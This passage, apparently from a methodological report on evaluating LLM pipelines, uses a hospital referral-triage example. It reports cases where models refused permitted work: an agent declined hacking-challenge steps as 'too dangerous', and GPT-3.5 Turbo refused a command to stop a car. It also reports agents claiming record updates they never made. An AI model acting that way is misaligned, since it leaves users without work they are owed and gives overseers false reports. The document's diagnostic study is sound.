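For stability, researchers have made the comparison that Rahman's experiment lacks. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested what GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, recommends to people with symptoms. Harada created 24 mild, 24 intermediate and 24 urgent cases by pairing invented people with symptom descriptions in Japanese. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. For most of the urgent cases, the only acceptable choices were going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

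The audit used two prompts, one written as a story and one as a list of attributes, and produced 3,342 usable outputs. Agreement in the table is the average share of runs that gave a case's most common action.

| Setting, urgent cases only | Agreement between runs (two prompts) | Recommended action not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.44 and 0.46 | 100% and 99.7% |
| Temperature 0 | 0.91 and 0.93 | 100% and 100% |
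| Temperature 1, enforced schema | Often higher than without the schema | 100% and 100% |

Only one of the 1,422 outputs for urgent cases recommended a sufficiently urgent action. At temperature 0, the model usually advised self-care for a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop. It made no serious errors on the mild and intermediate cases, so it behaved much like the program that labels every letter "routine". Lowering the temperature only made its mistakes more consistent. In some settings, its advice on what to do if symptoms got worse also fell short of emergency care more often when a schema was enforced.

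Both prompts told the model to act as a layperson, which may explain part of the failure. Harada also based the acceptable actions on Japanese emergency-care literature without asking clinicians to judge each case, though few clinicians would defend self-care for those three. The 18 unusable outputs all came from the urgent set. Even if all 18 had contained the right action, the error rate would still be 98.7%.

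Newer models do much better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three models 150 questions about breathing problems and repeated them ten days later. Fifty of the questions described emergencies.

| Model | Same clinical advice both times | Emergencies given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
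| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 22% |

Here the most stable model was also the safest, but *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with similar medical knowledge, those that applied concepts more consistently were more prone to known medical mistakes. Stability is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models.

It is more useful for deciding which of one model's answers to check. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in their original form and in three altered versions, such as one with the options reordered. They repeated this with up to ten kinds of alteration.

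| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. A person who reviewed only the inconsistent answers would read 10% of all answers and see 40% of the errors. The other 60% of the errors were in consistent answers, because most answers were consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that this pattern hardly depends on how much agreement counts as "consistent". This finding is weaker support than it seems, because their score for four multiple-choice answers is 1 if all four match and at most 0.59 otherwise, so most thresholds divide the answers the same way.

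### How the required format can change the answer

Asking for output in a fixed form can itself create or remove errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's health tool gave 52% of emergencies too little urgency. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure rests on four case descriptions in 16 variants each. They gave the basic version of those four cases to six other models:

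- With the original exam-style prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models gave too little urgency in 17% of answers.
- With a message in a patient's own style and a free-text answer, the figure was 50%.
- With the same message and a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

The scorers had placed all the free-text failures in the category "within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Each format produced new replies, so the study can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

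In an earlier test with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department, the correct answer, in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a multiple-choice option, and in all 25 when it answered freely. GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times in the first format and 25 times in the second, while two Claude models were right every time in both. The hospital should therefore test correctness with its pipeline's exact schema. For letters that the models get wrong, it could also ask for a free-text answer to see whether limiting the answer to two levels contributes to the errors.

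### Properties that no check covers

Fixed rules and reviewing models miss different errors. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared the two on argument graphs, which represent a text as statements linked by support or attack. They planted structural faults, such as a missing field or a circle of statements that support one another, in copies of 112 graphs made by human annotators.

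The fixed validator caught all 404 faults because the researchers kept only faults that its rules cover. The reviewing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught between 93% and 100% of each kind of fault in all three of its attempts. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. It took nearly three seconds per graph, compared with about a millisecond for the validator.

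The researchers also had the model fill in details for the same 112 texts. Where the schema listed permitted values, the model used only those. One field, for the type of reasoning in each argument, accepted any text, although the instructions asked for types from a standard classification. In 24 graphs (21%), the model entered something that was not a type of reasoning at all. The validator had no list to check the entries against, and Bąba and Chudziak argue that the reviewing model had no criterion either, so nothing checked whether the entries were types of reasoning.

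The paper's own data suggest that this claim is slightly too strong for the reviewing model. In the test on correct graphs, a program had filled in the types of reasoning mechanically. Of the reviewer's 261 objections, 218 concerned these types, and most of those were justified. A model can evidently notice some faults that the schema does not define, but nobody can rely on it to do so. The hospital's schema has the same gap for the supporting passage. A list of permitted values would not help with the urgency level, since the schema already lists both "routine" and "urgent".

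Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) describes a program that checks what AI agents pass to one another and can stop the work. The first version of the paper reported better results with the program in all six workflows tested, but in three of them the scoring had counted every early stop as a prevented fault. Elina then read all 94 stops and found that 35 were false alarms. In eight of these, the program had mistaken a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, for an omission. If the false alarms count as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with the program than without it.

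### Which letters experts should label

The remaining errors are in valid, stable output, and nobody can pick them out in advance. Random sampling is inefficient for finding them because 150 of the hospital's letters would include only seven or eight urgent ones. The hospital can instead start from patients whose later history shows that they needed urgent care, including some who were diagnosed late. It should choose their letters without looking at the pipeline's answers.

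| Letters | Number | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Past letters that consultants confirm as urgent | 100 | "Urgent", or referral to the nurse |
| Past letters that consultants confirm as routine | 50 | "Routine" |
| Copies of urgent letters without the page that made them urgent | 50 | Referral, with a note that the letter is incomplete |

The procedure used by Xiao and colleagues would suit the labelling well. Their panel decided on the right answers before any model replied. Two specialists then judged each answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled important disagreements. Two consultants who each spent five minutes per letter would need 25 hours in total to label the 150 complete letters. Using the incomplete copies would repeat Rahman's experiment, but with a right answer to compare the output against.

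Suppose the pipeline marks seven of the 100 urgent letters "routine", five of them with valid outputs and a unanimous vote. No check of format or agreement would catch those five. The rate of such hidden misses is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%. If the pipeline missed none, the true rate could still be about 3%. The uncertainty is greater with only 50 urgent cases, as in the study by Xiao and colleagues, where ChatGPT-5.5's four errors are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 19%.

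The three groups need separate results, because urgent letters are far more common in this set than in the hospital's post. The consultants should also write a few letters themselves about rare dangers such as the one from bleomycin.

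## Finding failure modes by reading individual runs

With a set of labelled letters, the hospital can count how many urgent ones its pipeline misses, but somebody has to read the traces to find out how it misses them. In a qualitative diagnostic evaluation, evaluators study individual runs closely to learn how and why a system fails, without estimating an overall success rate. They produce a list of failure modes, or recognisable ways of failing, such as "the model quotes the first symptom in the letter and overlooks later ones".

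### The procedure

Published studies differ in detail but share most of their steps. The hospital could follow them like this:

1. Choose the cases. Draw some letters at random and pick others because they look informative, such as those with split votes or repaired outputs. Keep the two groups separate.
2. Inject faults into some of the runs.
3. Read each trace from the scan to the queue, and write a note wherever something goes wrong.
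4. Label each failure with a short description that stays close to the trace, such as "ignored the weight loss on page 2".
5. Merge the labels into a taxonomy, a list of categories with definitions and examples.
6. Have a second person apply the definitions to the same traces without seeing the first person's labels.
7. Look for counterexamples: runs in which the supposed cause was present but the letter reached the right queue, and runs that failed without it.

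Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend that the runs chosen for reading include some that barely passed or failed, and successful ones that ended suspiciously early, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. In their example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. They read some low-scoring runs and found that the model had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", so the low score partly reflected refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these refusals, because models refuse in many different ways.

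The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) recorded the step where each failure occurred, a short description and a reason. They then marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. If the hospital's scanner drops a page and all three models then answer "routine", the earliest unrecovered failure is the missing page, and a better prompt would not help.

Merging labels takes more judgement. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 1,196 failures from public software projects and 397 from research papers into 65 types. The researchers merged labels that described the same mechanism, and split labels for failures that looked alike but had different causes, warning signs or remedies. For example, an agent that keeps repeating a failed request needs a limit on retries, but if a valid request failed because the outside service had changed, developers need to monitor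 the service instead. Whenever the researchers changed a category, they reviewed the failures they had already labelled.

### How well two people agree

When two people label the same traces, some of their labels will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

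Suppose two readers go through 50 of the hospital's traces and decide for each one whether a model overlooked a symptom:

| | Reader 2: yes | Reader 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: yes | 20 | 6 |
| Reader 1: no | 4 | 20 |

The two readers agree on 40 of the 50 traces, so pₒ is 0.80. Reader 1 answered "yes" for 52% of the traces and Reader 2 for 48%, so pₑ is 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

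Kappa can be low for a rare label even if the readers almost always agree. Suppose they also look for invented quotations. Both flag the same one trace, each flags two more that the other does not, and both answer "no" for the remaining 45. They agree on 92% of the traces, but pₑ is 0.887, so kappa is only 0.29. For this reason, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports plain agreement, which was 78%. Reporting both figures, along with the number of traces that received the label, lets the report's audience judge how reliable the label is.

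Agreement usually improves as labellers sharpen the definitions. Li and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot. In a later check, independent human labellers reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the kind of label and the source of the failures. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts needed five rounds to reach 0.85 on a sample of 50 runs. If they relabelled the same runs each time, that 0.85 partly reflects their discussions of those runs, and a fresh sample would be a better test. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators reached 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made them agree more often.

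### What scores concealed in 900 runs

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 traces, a random sample of 30 runs per model for three models on each of ten tasks. The models had to create files, copy lines from long texts, analyse tables and query databases. On the full benchmark, Granite 4 Small scored 58.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 74.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 92.2%.

One task had six questions about data in four tables. Granite succeeded in 1 of 30 runs and Llama in 2, but they failed in different ways. Granite usually read the tables and guessed the totals instead of calculating them, and sometimes it answered from made-up rows. Llama wrote programs to do the calculation, but in 14 of its 28 failed runs it repeated fragments of text endlessly, and in 12 it selected orders by ID when the question was about their value. A developer could tell Granite to use a program, but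 that instruction wouldn't help Llama because it already wrote programs.

DeepSeek failed in a more misleading way. When a question concerned a company that was not in the database, the correct answer was 0, but the model sometimes reported the figures of a company with a similar name. This counts the same as any other wrong answer in the score, but a manager who received those figures would have little reason to doubt them.

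Roig's benchmark also includes a version of this task with a hint to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company is missing. DeepSeek succeeded in 52.9% of 240 runs without the hint and 87.5% of 240 runs with it. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint did not mention. The improvement is good evidence for the diagnosis, although the figures don't show how much each of the hint's two instructions helped.

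Some of Roig's broader conclusions have less support. Roig claims that the ability to recover from errors "best predicts overall success", but compares only three models and does not test the prediction statistically. Recovery also overlaps with success by definition, since any run that ends well after an error has recovered. Roig attributes DeepSeek's reliability to its reinforcement learning because an earlier model with the same architecture scored only 59.4%, but acknowledges in the study's limitations that nobody outside the company can attribute the behaviour to a specific training method. The study also gives no figure for agreement between labellers.

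### Failures that also occur in successful runs

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 runs in which agents looked for the causes of faults in cloud computing systems. The researchers used MAST, an existing taxonomy of 14 ways that multi-agent systems fail. In the table, recall is the share of the correct causes that the agent found.

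| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that Gemini tends to fail because of a single problem, while errors accumulate in the other two models. That difference is plausible, but Gemini's average of 2.6 means that many of its failed runs also had several problems. The labels also show which problems lie behind a low score. For example, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, compared with 7% for Kimi and none for Gemini.

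Comparing failed runs with successful ones was the most useful part of the analysis. Kimi repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably have listed repetition as a defect, but engineers also check the same measurement several times while waiting for a repair to take effect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that evaluators should count how often a label appears in failed and successful runs before linking it to failure.

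Sebin and colleagues don't always follow that rule. They report that Kimi's actions contradicted its reasoning in 92% of its failed runs but give no matching figure for its successful ones. They class both this mismatch and poor checking of results as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. They also don't state who or what assigned the labels, so readers can't tell how closely another labeller would have agreed.

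### When a language model assigns the labels

Many researchers have a language model label the traces. In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) tested whether the labels depend on the choice of model. Four models answered questions about images using web search, producing 800 runs. A judging model checked the final answers and looked for six kinds of silent failure, in which the answer may look fine but the process behind it is unsound. Two other models, one from the same family as the first judge and one from a different family, then judged 100 of the runs again.

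| Label | Kappa, same family | Kappa, other family | Agreement, other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
| The answer contradicts the image | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| The agent invented a source | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| The searches were only for show | 0.565 | 0.301 | 66% |
| The cited source does not support the claim | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
| The agent did not really use the image | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |

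The sixth kind of failure, a right answer based on wrong evidence, was too rare to calculate a kappa. The two judges disagreed on three-quarters of the runs for the label in the last row. Its definition makes disagreement likely because it covers agents that make no image-related tool calls. One judge might apply the label to a model that recognises a picture without a search, while another might count recognising the picture as using the picture.

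This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that better models fail in different places instead of failing less. The strongest of the four, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the fewest unsupported citations and contradictions but was labeled most often as not using the image, and that label is the least reliable. Wu and colleagues got clearer evidence by replacing the images with blank ones. Gemini 3.1 kept only 2 of its 75 correct answers, and the text of those two questions contained enough information to answer them, so its correct answers did depend on the images.

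If an answer counts as correct only when the judge finds no silent failure, Gemini 3.1's accuracy falls from 61.3% to 54.0%, a difference of about nine answers. For the other models it falls by at most three percentage points. These reductions could change with another judge.

*MAESTRO* (2026) also found that judging models disagreed about the causes of failures even when they had identical inputs and definitions. Agreement between models from one family is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because the models may share a bias (*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, 2026). Comparing a model's labels with human labels is more informative. For *CooperBench* (2026), experts independently labelled 50 runs and matched the model's label in 48, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 99% for the agreement rate. Roig tried several ways of having models analyse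 the traces but gave up on the approach, because the models described convincing patterns, with examples, that did not always hold up when people checked them.

### Which claims a trace can support

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One trace | Model C answers "routine" despite the weight loss |
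| It is false that this cannot happen | One trace | The same trace refutes "Our models never overlook weight loss" |
| This causes the failure | An experiment that changes only the suspected cause | Remove the heartburn sentence and run the letter again many times |
| The failure has a certain frequency | A count in a defined, representative sample | Misses among 100 urgent letters drawn at random |
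| The failure never happens | No number of tests is enough | Tests can only set an upper limit |

One trace can also prove that a test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They checked the errors by hand, and another group had independently found many of them. Removing the 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a share of only 1.6% on the removed tasks. The rise alone proves little, because they had begun by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing difficult tasks always raises a score.

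Reading a trace can suggest a cause, which then needs to be tested with an experiment like Roig's hint or the blank images. Even people find it hard to identify causes by reading. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the two human annotators agreed on the cause of a problem in only 65% of cases.

### Tests that find no failure

If a failure occurs with probability p in each test and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

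p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 tests the exact bound is 9.5%, so a system that fails in almost one in ten cases could still pass all 30. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 tests with no failures.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source voice control system for cars. Software transcribes the driver's words, and a language model chooses a script to control the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models, without using a real car. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the three newer models chose the script for stopping.

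The refusal shows that a car with this system and this model could ignore an order to stop. One refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%, and a model with no refusals in 30 commands could still refuse up to 9.5% of the time. Only ten of the commands concerned junctions, and a model that passed all ten could still fail on up to 26% of such commands. These figures assume that the commands are a representative sample of what drivers say, but the researchers chose them to cover different situations. The researchers claim only that such failures exist and don't estimate how often they happen.

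Individual runs also reveal failures that do not show up in the study's main measure. This measure was the share of commands for which the model chose the same script as a simple keyword rule, and it ranged from 56.7% to 70%. In one run, the software transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", yet the model chose to stop, which counted as a match. In another, the transcript of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and the system chose to change to the left lane. The keyword rule also answers "Please speed up" with a lane change, so a match does not always mean the model chose well.

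The upper bound is also valid only if the tests are independent. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots how to prevent foot ulcers in patients with diabetes, and found no major safety errors in 140 answers. If those answers were independent tests, the upper bound on the rate of major errors would be 2.1%. But they all concerned the same 20 patients, so the share of patients for whom at least one answer contains a major error could be as high as 14%. Wen and colleagues rightly state that the result does not establish safety.

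### Why engineers look for failures before counting them

Reading individual runs can reveal failure modes but not how often they occur. Safety engineers would agree with critics who may call this a preliminary to measurement, but they would not consider it less valuable for that reason. In hazard analysis, they list the ways a system could cause harm before anyone uses it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) follow the same order in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, first asking "What could happen?" and then what they can measure about its likelihood and impact. A failure mode is the mechanism, and it becomes a risk once somebody adds a probability and the severity of the consequences.

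The order matters because nobody can count a failure without knowing what to look for. Before someone noticed the lane change after an empty transcript, no test would have had a category for it. Engineers can also often prevent a failure without knowing how often it occurs. Rejecting empty transcripts takes a few lines of code and is worth doing whether they occur once in a hundred journeys or once in a million. Frequency becomes important when the remedy is expensive, such as having a nurse read every letter at the hospital.

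Kirgis and colleagues add that reading a few runs closely yields more information than paying for more runs, though they don't measure this. It can't be true for rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 30 randomly chosen runs have only a 26% chance of including it, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. The procedure therefore also includes hand-picked cases and deliberate faults.

### Where the method goes wrong

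Hand-picked cases can give a distorted picture. A car that refuses to stop is more memorable than one that responds slowly, but with Gemini 3 Flash Preview the language model alone took an average of 17.5 seconds per command and once took 103. Delays like these could be the more serious problem for a driver. What evaluators find also depends on where they look. In the collection by Li and colleagues, failures from software projects mostly concerned tools and task execution, while those from research papers more often concerned planning and reasoning. They caution that this may reflect what each group notices and reports. Evaluators who publish a striking trace should therefore state how many traces they read and why they chose this one.

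Developers who evaluate their own system may excuse its faults because they know what each step was meant to do, but that knowledge can also be useful. Roig, who works for the company that built the benchmark, could report that its instructions had accidentally left out a rule allowing only one tool call per turn. An outsider might have blamed Llama for breaking a rule it had never received. The hospital's developers could therefore help interpret the traces while other people assign the labels. Dubois and colleagues advise that labellers should not know what result the researcher expects.

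A taxonomy may also fit only the systems it was developed on. When Li and colleagues compared their 65 failure types with MAST, 63% of the failures from software projects and 67% of those from papers belonged to types that MAST lacks. They also examined 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas the comparison of types had predicted 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only 0.32, so even whether a failure fits a taxonomy is partly a matter of opinion. MAST makes finer distinctions than their taxonomy about how agents work together, though.

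The hospital's pipeline has fixed stages and a vote, so it can fail in ways that a taxonomy of failures for agents that choose their own steps would not cover, such as a repair that changes the majority vote. If the hospital starts from a published list, it should add an "other" category with room for an explanation, as Dubois and colleagues suggest. When many failures end up there, the hospital needs to reread the traces and write its own categories.

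## Reporting an evaluation that has no headline score

Once the hospital has its counts and its list of failure modes, people who never saw the traces have to decide what to make of them. An accuracy score would at least allow a rough comparison with other systems. Without one, readers depend on how well the evaluators describe what they did. They need to know:

- which version of every model, prompt, schema and program the evaluators tested, and when
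- how they chose the cases, and which ones they left out
- which faults they provoked, and how the pipeline responded
- how strict the parser was, and which repairs the software could make
- what each percentage is a percentage of
- how many cases reached the fallback, and how serious those cases were
- how often models or repeated runs disagreed, and what the pipeline did then
- who labelled the answers and failures, what they could see, and how often they agreed
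- which claims the evaluators do not make

A correct count can mislead if its denominator is missing. Pan and colleagues analysed how often four companies' driverless cars dropped out of autonomous mode during tests on California roads. The companies rank in a different order by number of these events than by events per mile.

Readers should also be able to tell which findings a program can verify from the trace and which are a judge's opinion. Bousetouane separates the two. Some agents in that study claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool for it, which anyone with the trace can confirm. A score from a judging model, however, may change with the judge. Bousetouane also reports the median of ten runs for each setup. The median can look normal even if four of the ten runs went badly, so a safety report should also give the worst run.

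### What published papers leave out

Few research papers report this much. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on pipelines built on language models, and checked for eight items needed to repeat the evaluation. Randomness controls, such as the number of runs or the starting value for the random number generator, were missing from 75% of the papers, intermediate traces from 61%, and the prompts or criteria for judging the output from 37%. On average, a paper fully reported 3.2 of the eight items.

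These percentages may be somewhat high because Pattnayak and Bhatia counted unclear cases as missing. Their sample also includes the GPT-4 technical report, which mainly evaluates a model rather than a pipeline. They did not test whether the missing items affected any results.

They also tried to reconstruct the evaluation setup in 20 of the papers, using only the paper and its appendix, and report that this worked for two. Success required full details of the model, the prompts and the settings that control how the model picks its words. Their breakdown shows that none of the 20 papers fully specified any of the three, so by their own criterion the number should be zero.

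Their remedy is a card with ten fields, which fall into three groups:

- The system: its type, the model's version and settings, the prompts, the tools, and a snapshot of any documents it searches
- The scoring: the prompts or criteria for judging, the judging model and how it decides, and the metrics and how the evaluators combine them
- The runs: the intermediate traces and the randomness controls

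The card is meant to help others repeat an evaluation, though it can't help if a company has withdrawn the model. It has no explicit field for the repair rules or for what happened to unusable replies. Even if the hospital filled in all ten fields, a reader would still have to search the traces to find the 20 letters that reached the nurse.

### Infrastructure errors and model errors

Suppose 4 of those 20 letters reached the nurse because a provider's server did not reply, and the other 16 because a model's output stayed malformed. As before, 10 of the 20 are urgent.

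| Cause | Letters | Urgent | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply from the server | 4 | 0 | Try again later or use another provider |
| Output still malformed after repair | 16 | 10 | Change the prompt, the length limit or the model |

The two causes need separate counts because they have different remedies and affect different letters. Server failures usually don't depend on what a letter contains, so the first group should resemble the other letters. In the second group, 10 of 16 letters are urgent, which suggests that something about urgent letters makes the models' output fail. Separate counts also make comparisons between models fairer. In the test with grid-world scenes, for example, the 81 failed requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash were no evidence of how well it writes JSON.

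Infrastructure errors still belong in the report. Pan and colleagues class them as system failures, alongside wrong predictions, and a patient whose letter gets no answer is no better off if the model was not at fault. The hospital therefore needs one rate for the whole service, 980 of 1,000 letters (98.0%), and another for the models' output, 980 of 996 (98.4%). The rate of server failures is harder to predict than the rate of model errors because a short trial may not include an outage.

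Evaluators should define the two categories before the test, or they may be tempted to class unwelcome results as infrastructure errors. A simple rule is to count a missing reply or a server's error code as infrastructure, and any text from the model as the model's output. Blocks by content filters fit neither category and need a separate count, because the filters react to content and could block the same kind of letter every time.

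### A one-page report

The report below covers the invented trial and reuses the counts from earlier examples. It calculates disagreement by applying the 85% rate of unanimous answers to the 980 letters that reached the vote.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Sorting referral letters into an urgent and a routine queue |
| System | Models A, B and C; prompt 7, schema 3, software 2.1; tested in November 2026 |
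| Cases | 1,000 letters in order of arrival, none excluded; 50 urgent, 950 routine |
| Labels | A panel of consultants, who did not see the pipeline's answers |
| Parser and repairs | Strict parser; fixed rules for surrounding text, syntax and field names; up to three new requests; no filling of empty fields |
| Format, by letter | 920 valid at once, 45 repaired by fixed rules, 15 repaired by a new request, 20 unusable |
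| Fallback | 20 letters to the nurse: 10 urgent, 10 routine; 16 after malformed output, 4 after server errors |
| Disagreement | 833 of 980 votes unanimous, 147 split; the majority decided |
| Repeated runs | None, so no flip rate |
| Faults provoked | Changed one model's "urgent" to "routine": the letter about trouble swallowing entered the routine queue without a warning |
| Faults not tested | Failure of all three models; missing pages |
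| Records | Auditors detected 36 of 40 planted faults and located 22 |
| Failure modes | Models overlooked symptoms; two readers agreed on 40 of 50 traces (kappa 0.60) |
| Correctness | Not counted on these letters; in a separate set, the pipeline marked 7 of 100 urgent letters "routine" |
| Claims not made | That the pipeline sorts 98% of letters correctly, that it can work without the nurse, or that these results will hold after an update |

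The entry on correctness is the report's main weakness. Ten of the 50 urgent letters went to the nurse, so the other 40 reached the vote. The panel has already read all of them, so the hospital would need only about an hour to count how many of the 40 ended up in the routine queue, and readers should ask why it hasn't.

### "98% usable outputs"

A manager might condense this page into one sentence for the hospital's board:

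> The pipeline produced usable outputs for 98% of referral letters and safely referred the rest to staff.

The number is right, but most readers would take "usable" to mean that the answer was good enough to act on, when it only means that software could read the output, sometimes after repair. The figure also combines routine letters, where 940 of 950 outputs were usable (98.9%), with urgent ones, where only 40 of 50 were (80%). Whether "safely" is accurate depends on how soon the nurse reads the letters, which nobody measured.

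A fair summary is longer:

> Software could read the output for 920 of 1,000 letters without repair and for 60 more after repair. For 15 of those 60, a model had to answer again. The other 20 letters, including 10 of the 50 urgent ones, went to a nurse. The models disagreed on 147 of the 980 letters they voted on. These counts do not show how many letters the pipeline sorted correctly. In a separate test, the pipeline marked 7 of 100 urgent letters "routine".

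If the board will read only one sentence, the last one is the most important.

### From the report to a safety case

Whether to use the pipeline is a further decision, and in safety-critical industries the usual basis for it is a safety case. This is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each of them directly. For the hospital, part of the argument could look like this:

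| Smaller claim | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A letter without a usable output goes to the nurse, and the record shows it | All 20 such letters did | Supported, but needs more tests |
| The nurse reads these letters in time | None | Open |
| The pipeline puts very few urgent letters in the routine queue | 7 of 100 urgent letters marked "routine" | Not supported |
| Staff notice if an update makes the output worse | Separate counts of raw, repaired and unusable outputs | Open until the first update |

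The criteria in this evaluation can support the first claim without ground truth. Twenty letters are too few, since even finding no exceptions among them would be compatible with exceptions in up to 14% of cases. But testers can deliberately cause as many failures as they like, and 300 failures without an exception would lower that limit to about 1%. They can also read the code that sends letters to the nurse.

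The same criteria cannot support the third claim, because the program that labels every letter "routine" would also do well on them. Only a comparison with the right answers can support it, and in the example that comparison counts against the claim. The hospital would have to improve the pipeline or have a person check the routine queue, and then write the safety case for that arrangement.

Pan and colleagues describe a similar document, the reliability case, which also lists the changes that make its evidence out of date. They filled one in for the California car tests before interpreting the data. It covered the intended function, the conditions of use, the definition of failure and the limits of the evidence. Waymo's rate of events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after Pan and colleagues allowed for how unevenly the events were spread, the data were compatible with no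 change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act will also require systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention raw replies or repairs, so a triage system's logs might comply even if an auditor could not replay a decision from them.

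*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The hospital's results on fallbacks and provoked faults would be relevant evidence on resilience. Providers must also declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use.

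The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates from which these duties apply:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
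| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, even without a change |

The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients. The hospital's pipeline handles letters from family doctors, not emergency cases, so it may fall outside that entry, though it could still be high-risk as a medical device. Osborne Clarke adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, if one module of a larger AI system has a listed use, the whole system is high-risk. A developer therefore could not exempt most of a pipeline by treating its stages as separate systems.

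A report without accuracy figures could not satisfy Article 15 on its own, however good its evidence on fallbacks and records. It could still form part of the evidence, because the accuracy figures must appear in the instructions for use, not in every evaluation report. The article also does not require a single overall percentage. A provider could declare the share of urgent letters that the pipeline misses and the share of routine letters that it marks urgent, which would be far more informative for a hospital than an overall percentage.

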